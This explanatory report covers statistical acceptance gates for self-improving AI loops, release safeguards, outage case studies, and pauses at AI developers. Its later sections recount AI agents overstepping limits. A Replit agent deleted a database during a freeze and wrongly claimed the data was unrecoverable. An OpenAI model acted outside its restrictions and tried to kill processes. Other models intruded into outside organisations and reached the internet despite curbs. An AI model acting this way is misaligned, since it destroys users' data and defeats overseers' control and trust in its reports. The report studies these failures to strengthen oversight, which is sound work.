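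They argue that SAGE helps most on benchmarks where the greedy gate has the highest regression rate. LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this explanation, but the other three benchmarks don't. On SpreadsheetBench, the greedy gate's regression rate averaged about 17% across the four models, and SAGE improved the final score by only 2.6 points. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulated environment, the regression rate averaged about 6%, but SAGE improved the final score by 6.8 points.

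### Training a model under a strict gate

Wu and colleagues also ran their gate on real model training, though only for two attempts. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories. In each round they made three copies of the incumbent, trained them further at different learning rates, and chose the best copy on a development set. The gate then compared this candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 images drawn at random from a separate pool.

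In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 images and the incumbent alone on 954. The gate accepted the candidate, which was 11.9 points better. In the second round, the new candidate was 0.43 points better on the development set, but in the confirmation test it won on 401 images and lost on 405, so the gate refused it.

A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted model scored 77.4%, up from 65.4% for the original, and the refused model was only 0.04 points better than the one it would have replaced. An ordinary 5% test would also have refused that model, so the run gives no evidence that the lifetime budget helped.

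The resources required were very different from those in the agent experiments. Training the three copies took about 70 minutes per round, while running the two models on the 25,000 test images took about half a minute. When candidates take a long time to produce and test data are plentiful, strict testing adds very little to the total time.

This was a single training run, which Wu and colleagues designed after an earlier version produced no improvement worth testing. They also no longer count several older training results as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds for those results do not support acceptance.

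### What a proof covers and what one run measures

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tested a gate in a different way. Soni's gate follows five rules:

- It adopts a candidate only if the candidate brings a strict, verified gain and has passed adversarial tests.
- The loop cannot edit the gate.
- Operators can reverse every adoption in one step.
- The gate refuses a candidate if the only test results come from an outdated test set.
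- It judges correctness by an outside check, whatever confidence the model reports in its own answers.

A program checked all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate and found no rule violations. To show that the program could find faults, Soni gave it five deliberately broken gates, one for each rule, and it caught all five.

This proof covers the gate's logic and assumes that one input, whether the candidate has a verified gain, is correct. If a lucky test result makes a worse candidate look better, the gate can follow all five rules and still wrongly accept it. Statistical tests address this problem, so they complement the gate's rules.

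Soni then tested the gate on a real system. In one run, a small model adopted a strategy it had proposed, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. The loop adopted no changes on the kinds of task that a capable model already solved.

The account of this run does not give the number of questions, which matters because a rise from 2 correct answers out of 10 to 7 would be much weaker evidence than a rise from 200 out of 1,000 to 700. The run also did not compare the gate with any other. Soni says a naive gate would have accepted both refused candidates. However, a greedy gate that compared accuracy would also have refused the less accurate one. The results come from Soni's own tests, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

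Soni's system automatically adopts a change to its own safety policy if the change makes the policy stricter and passes the tests. A change that loosens the policy always needs a person's approval, so if nobody responds, the existing, stricter policy stays in force.

### How often changes help on live products

An acceptance rule's results depend on how many of the proposed changes are good. Companies have measured this on live products by randomly showing each user the old or new version, then comparing the metric the change was meant to improve.

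Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the intended measure, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. GrowthBook, which sells software for such tests, lists lower success rates in *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, with 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing and 10% each for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Airbnb had the lowest success rate of these, with 92% of ideas failing, according to Kohavi in an interview passage collected in Lenny Distilled's *Most experiments fail*.

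These figures come from particular companies, and some are more than ten years old. Optimizely, another software vendor, found in a broader sample that around 12% of its customers' experiments won on their main measure. Optimizely's *Lessons learned from 173K experiments* covers a larger set and gives much higher win rates, 58% for well-designed experiments and 35% for poor ones. Those rates presumably use a different definition of a win, so they don't show that ideas have improved.

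When fewer changes help, a passing result is less reliable, even from a proper statistical test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes help, and the test detects 80 of them. If 2.5% of the other 900 pass by luck, about 22 of the roughly 102 changes that pass don't help, or about 22%. GrowthBook gives the same figure for companies with a 10% success rate. At Microsoft's rate of one in three, the share is 5.9%. GrowthBook attributes that higher rate partly to Microsoft's work on ideas before testing them. A loop can similarly screen out weak candidates before they reach the gate.

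Improvements were easier to find in the experiments on acceptance gates. In half of Wu and colleagues' simulated settings, 45% of the candidates helped, and Gao and colleagues' agents began with faults that were easy to repair. For a more realistic case, suppose that 10% of the support agent's rewrites make it 1 point better, 25% make it 1 point worse and the rest have no effect. These shares are close to the bottom of the range that Optimizely's *127,000 experiments* describes as healthy, which is 10% to 30% wins, and 35% to 40% wins and losses combined.

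Over 40 nights, the greedy gate would then adopt between two and three of the four good rewrites and about four of the ten bad ones. The agent would adopt nearly 20 changes in total and end about 1 point worse than it started, so refusing everything would have been slightly better. In Wu and colleagues' exercise with the curves, refusing everything was by far the worst choice. The difference comes from the quality of the proposals, which an operator should estimate before choosing a gate. People proposed most of the changes in the company figures, and a model's proposals could have a higher or lower success rate.

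### Harm that the score leaves out

Live tests can also detect some kinds of damage that the experiments on gates could not. Optimizely advises companies to watch three to five measures in every test besides the one they want to improve. None of the four experimental papers reports similar measurements of harm outside the score.

The loops also ran on fixed sets of tasks for at most 40 rounds, which is less than six weeks for a nightly loop. None faced customers whose requests changed or a proposer that had months to learn the gate's weaknesses. The researchers all tested gates they had designed themselves and chose the settings for the rival gates. Other researchers have studied the separate question of whether a model complies with an order to shut down.

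### How strict a gate should be

Gao and colleagues see the poor results of the two gates with lifetime limits as a sign that such limits are too conservative in practice. Wu and colleagues regard tolerating small losses, or limiting only the share of bad changes, as a different goal, not a better way to reach the same one. The gate in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accepts a candidate only if the lower end of the estimated gain is above a minimum useful amount, because a tiny gain can be statistically clear and still make no practical difference.

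The support agent shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent get different results on 40 of the 200 test tasks. Each gate would need at least this record to accept the candidate:

| Gate | Wins and losses needed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST with a 10-point margin, after four acceptances | 20 to 20 | 0 points |
| Greedy | 21 to 19 | 1 point |
| TRUST with a 10-point margin, before any acceptance | 23 to 17 | 3 points |
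| SAGE at the 5% level | 26 to 14 | 6 points |
| Lifetime limit of 5%, first attempt | 27 to 13 | 7 points |
| Minimum useful gain of 2 points, at 95% confidence | 28 to 12 | 8 points |
| Lifetime limit of 5%, tenth attempt | 31 to 9 | 11 points |

These figures omit the allowances that some gates make for reused tasks or a biased evaluator. They also depend on the number of tasks in the test. TRUST can accept a candidate with no measured gain here because the 160 ties count in the candidate's favour. With 40 tasks, far fewer ties occur, so TRUST is much stricter at the same margin.

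Small changes in the margin can have large effects. Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model. It accepted no changes with a margin of zero and gained 4.9 points with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 10 points, it gained 11.6 points, and 10% of the changes it accepted were no better than the version they replaced. A margin of 15 points produced the same gain, but that share rose to 58%, close to the greedy gate's 65%. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the best margin in advance, so a company would have to look for it on its own tasks.

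On present evidence, the most useful step is to test each candidate statistically instead of accepting every higher score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PACE tested each candidate without any limit for the whole run, and almost eliminated inferior changes while keeping most of the gain. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, testing each candidate at the 5% level matched or beat the lifetime budget on final score and used fewer resources.

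The case for a lifetime limit rests mainly on situations these experiments did not test, such as loops that run for years or a single change that could do severe damage. In the long run, such a limit can also block improvements. Wu and colleagues prove that, in their simulated model, a gate with a fixed lifetime budget and a fixed maximum number of observations per test will accept only finitely many changes, even if every candidate is an improvement.

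## What software and trading failures show about stopping

The gates in those experiments evaluated candidates on test tasks. Companies that release software many times a day usually add a trial on real users, because a test environment never quite matches the live service. When a bad change gets past both checks, somebody has to stop it, and several companies have published detailed accounts of such incidents.

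### How an automated release pipeline decides

In a canary release, a small share of users or machines gets the new version first, while the rest stay on the old one as a control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of 20%.

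The pipeline then compares the two groups automatically. It has to measure them separately because a 20% failure rate in one group and almost none in the other can average out to 1% overall, which may look like ordinary noise. It also has to measure them over the same period, because comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday mixes the effect of the change with the difference between weekday and weekend users. That period should be no longer than the trial. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the pipeline uses hourly error counts, it may reject the new version for errors that happened before the trial began.

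Google's engineers recommend watching no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reveal problems users would notice. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, and operators who see too many start to ignore the canary or turn it off. For the support agent, sensible measures would be refunds per conversation, complaints, and requests for a human.

If the canary looks healthy, the pipeline gives the new version to a larger group and repeats the comparison, a process called a staged rollout. If the canary does much worse than the control, the pipeline can return the canary users to the old version (an automatic rollback) or pause and call an engineer. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared service that does these comparisons at Google. The choice between rolling back and calling someone matters most when nobody answers, because a paused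 rollout protects the other 95% of users but leaves the canary group on the bad version until the engineer responds.

AWS recommends using feature flags to turn off one feature without withdrawing a whole release. Engineers can also use flags to turn on a release's new features one at a time, according to *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of a Google handbook (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020). In May 2025, however, a configuration change at Google Cloud mistakenly disabled a flag, and customers had trouble creating virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025).

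There is little published evidence on how much harm canaries prevent. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Google Cloud, which helped build the release tool Waze uses, published the estimate.

Canaries often miss rare faults. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, and 5% of them go to a new version that reveals a stranger's address in one conversation out of 200. The chance that this happens at least once in the canary's first day, which covers 50 conversations, is about 22%. If the fault needs a trigger that doesn't occur during the trial, it won't appear at all, however many users take part.

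### The reliability budget

Some failures will always reach users, so a company has to decide how many it will accept. Google's engineers do this with an error budget. A team sets a reliability target below 100%, and the difference between the target and 100% is the amount of failure it allows itself. According to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a 99.9% target permits about 43 minutes of downtime a month.

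The budget can also count failed requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses the example of an online game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. With a 99.9% target, 1,000 of them may fail. At a steady rate of about 1,500 requests an hour, a new version that fails 20% of its requests would use up the whole budget in about 3 hours and 20 minutes if it handled all of them, or in nearly three days if it were a canary handling 5%.

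When the service has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, including changes to data, until the service is back within its target. The game keeps running during the freeze. Security fixes are exempt, as are fixes for the most urgent class of bug, for which everyone drops other work.

In the meantime, the developers must work on reliability if their own code or procedures used up the budget. They may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases. A separate rule requires a written analysis and at least one top-priority repair after any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, which is 200 failed requests in this example.

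A number therefore triggers the freeze without a manager having to call for it. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires. Thurgood does not specify whether releases stay frozen until that decision, so a company that adopts the policy should add a default. Google's *Implementing SLOs* also recommends that one person own the reliability target and have the power to make tradeoffs between new features and reliability.

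This budget measures harm users have already suffered, and it refills as old failures drop out of the four-week window. An acceptance gate's statistical error budget instead limits the chance of future mistakes over the gate's lifetime, so it never refills.

A refilled error budget is a convenient criterion for resuming releases, but waiting may not be enough to refill it. Google Cloud describes a fault that makes 0.15% of requests fail and that nobody can trace for weeks. The fault uses 1.5 times the monthly budget every month, so under Thurgood's rule the freeze would last until somebody repaired it. In another Google Cloud scenario, an outage has stopped but its cause is unknown. The engineers may resume releases if they have added enough protection to be confident that a repeat would do less harm and be easier to trace.

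### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its automated order router bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

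The router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the exchanges. From July 27, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, for a trading programme that started on August 1. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. After a code change in 2005, Power Peg no longer had access to the count of shares already traded, so it couldn't detect when an order was complete. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg.

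When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out small orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, lagged in heavy trading, and wasn't connected to the router, so staff couldn't use it to stop the orders.

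Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those servers began running it too and the losses grew faster. If the technicians had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would not have sent any orders to the market.

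Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit. Some trading rules now require firms to have a kill function. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

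Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). Because the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, no court tested the SEC's account. That account is still more independent than most accounts of software failures, which come from the company that caused them. Such a company knows the details best, but it chooses what to publish and has customers to reassure.

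### Changes that reached every machine at once

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent customers' computers a data file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind the file, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The new file required a specific value, so the software tried to read the 21st input and went past the end of its list.

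The company's automatic checker approved the file because it too assumed 21 inputs. All 12 automated test cases had accepted any value in the last field. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on its four previous successes with files of this type. None of those files used the 21st input, so their success was not evidence that a file using it would work.

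CrowdStrike had a staged rollout, but only for new versions of the software itself. Its own staff got those first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the data files. Customers' computers received the file by default if they were online, and only CrowdStrike could stop it from spreading.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The review doesn't include the time of the first warning, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before the company noticed the problem. Computers that connected later were safe, but the withdrawal didn't revive those that had already crashed, because a machine that can't start can't receive a rollback over the network. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online again. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and staged deployment for the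 data files, and it lets customers decide when to receive them.

Google Cloud had a similar failure on June 12, 2025, even though it had released the faulty code gradually. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the code was added to a program that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits. Google released it region by region from May 29. But the faulty part ran only when the program met a certain kind of policy data, and none arrived during the rollout, so the staged release did not test it.

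On June 12, 2025, policy data with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. The checking program crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again. Google had prepared a "red button" to turn off this part of the program. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The button was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions after 40. In the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours.

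*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, notes that the new code had a red button but no feature flag, although in the blogger's experience such buttons are normally built on flags. With only a red button, new code runs everywhere until somebody turns it off, whereas a flag that is off by default lets engineers turn the code on one region at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers, and now intends to require flags that are off by default for all changes to critical programs.

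Google also decided to change what happens when the checking program fails. During the outage, requests failed along with it. In future they should go through unchecked, which engineers call failing open. That is probably less harmful for a check on usage limits, but it would be a poor default for checks in general. If the program that enforces the support agent's refund limit crashes, failing open would let the agent pay out any amount, while failing closed, which blocks the refunds, would leave some customers waiting for their money.

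### A faulty file every five minutes

Of the systems in these accounts, Cloudflare's bot detection is the closest to an improvement loop. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Its bot detection depends on a file listing the characteristics that a machine-learning model examines. Every five minutes, a program writes a new version of the file and sends it to the entire network without anyone approving it.

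*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), describes the failure. A change to database permissions caused the program to list many characteristics twice in its file. The file normally held about 60 characteristics, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to websites that use Cloudflare saw error pages.

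At first, only part of the database had the new permissions. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers thought this looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

An automated test caught the problem within three minutes of the first errors reaching customers, but engineers took almost three hours to stop the program from producing new files. By then it had gone through about 35 more cycles. They then put an old file back by hand, and most traffic recovered within minutes. They needed both steps because every part of the database was by then producing bad files, and without the stop, the next cycle would have replaced the old file with another bad one.

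The size limit correctly detected a bad file, but the software then crashed. If it had made the no-op decision to keep using the previous file, the outage would have been far smaller. Cloudflare has since said that its software will fall back on a known good state when it receives a corrupt or oversized file.

An older version of Cloudflare's software, which some customers were still using, wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero but did not crash. Websites with rules for blocking bots therefore also turned away real people. A canary that counted only crashes and error pages would have passed that version.

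### When the kill switch causes the outage

In November, Prince listed more network-wide kill switches among the remedies. Less than three weeks later, on December 5, Cloudflare caused another outage by using an existing kill switch.

Cloudflare (2025) was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer for inspecting requests, to protect customers against a newly discovered security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so engineers decided to turn the tool off. They followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch for the rules that ran it.

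The switch had worked several times before, but no one had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. It skipped the rule as intended. Code that ran later looked for the rule's results, found nothing, and returned an error for every affected request. That bug had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

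The switch's speed made this worse, because its instruction reached all servers within seconds, while the larger buffer was being rolled out gradually. Cloudflare later named instant worldwide changes as the main thing the two outages had in common, and made a controlled rollout for such changes its most important repair. A kill switch needs that speed in an emergency, but operators could use the slower route whenever there is time. The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so Cloudflare could have switched it off on a few servers first and checked the result. A switch that may have to work everywhere at once also needs testing beforehand on every kind of rule or function it might have to stop.

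Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the outage as an example of a safety system causing a failure. The outage doesn't show that kill switches do more harm than good. Cloudflare says the same switch had helped in earlier incidents, but gives no dates, details or number of uses. Companies publish long accounts of their outages but seldom write about the ones they avoided, so outsiders can't calculate how often such switches fail.

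Both Cloudflare outages also began with work to improve security. Under a policy like Thurgood's, security fixes could have gone ahead even during a freeze. That exemption makes sense because attackers could exploit an unfixed flaw during a four-week freeze, but an exempt change can still do damage and needs a canary as much as any other.

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. On February 20, 2026, a change made as part of the resilience programme caused another outage (Cloudflare, 2026). The change was a new automatic task for withdrawing internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare's network, and it was meant to replace a manual process that engineers considered risky. By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented the November and December outages.

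### A freeze that existed only as an instruction

A freeze also has to restrict whatever is making the changes. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the data in his live database after he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but a rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases.

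The person with the right to stop the agent gave a clear order in advance. The order failed because it was only text in a conversation, while the agent still had permission to change the database. Under Carey's argument about off switches, the system being stopped should not decide whether to obey. Removing the agent's write access would have enforced the freeze however the agent interpreted its instructions. The agent was also unreliable about whether its mistake could be reversed, so the operator needs a separate way to check this and restore the data.

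### Where the minutes went

Google and Cloudflare published enough detail to show how long each part of a stop took. The times are in minutes from the start of the failure:

| Failure | First alarm or response | Source identified | Stop or repair in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 | 129 | 182 |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 | Soon after the change | 25 |

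Faster alarms would have saved at most three minutes in any of these cases. In November, engineers spent most of the time finding out what to stop. At Google, the fault spread in seconds, and although engineers found the source quickly, they needed another 30 minutes to prepare and deploy the red button.

An operator can avoid losing time to diagnosis by deciding in advance to reverse the latest change whenever an alarm follows it closely. In December, that rule would probably have ended the outage within a few minutes, since the alarm came three minutes after the change. The rule would have been harder to apply in November, because the database change came 23 minutes before the first customer errors and new files had gone out since. At Knight, reversing the latest change made the problem worse.

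Halting an improvement loop is easier than any of these repairs because it doesn't require a diagnosis. As soon as refunds look wrong, the support agent's operator can stop new rewrites and turn off the agent's ability to issue refunds, just as Knight should have disconnected its router. The operator can then take time to work out which page to restore.

### The case against freezes

Google Cloud (2018) calls freezing releases a last resort, for when earlier efforts have not made the service reliable enough. A milder remedy is to agree that developers will spend more of each fortnight on reliability while releases continue.

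The main argument for a freeze is that changes cause most failures, roughly 70% of outages according to Thurgood. But a freeze postpones most changes without cancelling them, so it may only delay the outages they would cause.

Changes held back during a freeze may also be released all at once. Suppose developers finish 50 changes during a freeze, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If they release the changes one at a time, each release carries a 1% risk, and when one fails, engineers know which change was responsible. If they release all 50 together, there is about a 39% chance that the release contains at least one serious fault. The expected number of faults is the same, but engineers have 50 changes to check for the cause, and a rollback withdraws the good changes too. The combined release can also fail in new ways, because 50 changes form 1,225 pairs that might not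 work together.

Google's chapter on canaries also argues for small, frequent releases, which are easier to reverse and bring repairs to users sooner. It relies on engineering experience and doesn't compare measured results from teams that freeze releases and teams that don't. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, since teams freeze releases when their services are already in trouble. The 2014 Meta outage, in which a finished repair sat unreleased for two months, shows that waiting can do harm, but not how often.

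The objection is strongest when people keep producing changes during the freeze. An improvement loop that has fully halted produces no candidates, so it has no backlog to release when it restarts. The next rewrite of the support agent's instructions starts from the page in use, and the gate evaluates it separately. If an operator blocks only adoption and lets the second model keep writing, a backlog builds up. After a ten-night freeze there may be ten untried rewrites, and merging them into one page would create the kind of large release that Google's engineers warn against.

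Urgent repairs are harder, because a halt delays them even if no backlog forms. Thurgood's exemptions let people make such repairs while everything else stays frozen. Similarly, while a loop stays halted, a named engineer could correct the agent's instructions by hand and try the correction on a small share of customers first.

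## Pauses, rollbacks and withheld releases at AI developers

Deciding whether to release a new AI model is a larger version of the nightly decision at the support agent's gate. The model takes months to produce, and it can do harm during training or testing, before the decision to release it. Developers have therefore had to stop work at several stages, from early training to public use. At least eight such stops became public between April 2025 and November 2026, six at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

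### An update that OpenAI released and withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. In an account published a week later, OpenAI said the update had scored well in automated tests and the few users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. With no test for flattery, OpenAI had only this vague warning to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

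By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

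The trial on users could not have settled the matter, because people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them, and a larger trial would only have measured their preferences more precisely.

### A halt to staff access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. OpenAI does not say who made the decision.

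Withdrawing access could not undo everything the model had done. In one incident, researchers had told it to post the results of a test only to OpenAI's internal chat, but it submitted them to a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

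OpenAI halted staff use of the model but continued working on it. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. If the user doesn't respond, the session presumably stays paused.

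Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It gives no counts and acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same act twice. Its severity ratings are sometimes generous. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

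OpenAI gives no start or end date for the halt. Limited access had resumed several weeks before July 20, so the public learned of the halt only after it ended. OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since then.

### The summer of the Hugging Face intrusion

A day later, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The intrusion happened during testing, so it does not contradict the statement about staff use, but it shows the weakness of repairing only the activity that failed last. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on training its most capable models with reinforcement learning (RL),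 in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs or actions. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most capable models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it restart. Some needed only the new controls, while others needed further changes.

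OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them (red-teaming) and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, describing it in the past tense.

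OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, and the company's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to August 28. Before starting this run, OpenAI wanted results from smaller ones, including more evidence that the models behaved as intended. That order is sensible because abandoning a small run wastes less. But the August post states no test result or failure rate that would have counted as enough, so outsiders could not check whether the largest run met its condition. A gate for the support agent can avoid this problem by specifying in advance that 26 wins and 14 losses are sufficient.

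A second concern arose during the same weeks, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the level of cyberattack ability that the company classes as Critical. On August 7, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Paused workloads stayed off until they were upgraded, and many were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

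The effects of the two triggers are hard to separate. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had made them more urgent. *Path to Astra* says that the company paused certain training after the incident to harden its systems. If the intrusion was the main reason for the pause, OpenAI was reacting to harm already done. If the main reason was Astra's abilities, the company was partly fulfilling a written commitment, since Fortune reports that OpenAI's policy required a pause in development at the Critical level.

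On July 30, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found three intrusions by Claude into outside organisations. It then stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause on September 1, but some high-risk environments remained closed.

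Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its pause, reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Anthropic revealed its own pause about two weeks later, which seems at odds with that claim.

### The September pause

The next incident probably happened on September 20. OpenAI's incident report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, gives that date. In a later post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*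 gives the date as September 2, probably a typo that dropped the zero.

On that day, an agent in a training run reached the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, had assumed that the agent could not do this and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. An alert did go off, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Training continued while staff tried to work out whether it should have stopped. They ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The August rules expected staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

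OpenAI abandoned that run permanently, even though the run's training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. It later also stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The October notice refers to resuming "internal inference", meaning the company's own use of the models, so customers presumably kept their access.

News reports at first linked the wider pause to other incidents. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, Condon (2026) reports that the decision came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Both sets of events may have influenced OpenAI, but in its incident report the company attributes the pause to the September 20 run.

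The length of the pause also depends on the order of events. OpenAI counts 11 days from the incident, when it stopped one training run. If the wider pause began on September 25, it lasted six days.

For this pause, at least, OpenAI published conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then carry out more red-teaming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and errors in the company's own configuration. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime, and OpenAI learned a good deal in a short time. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1, with its most capable models barred from the internet.

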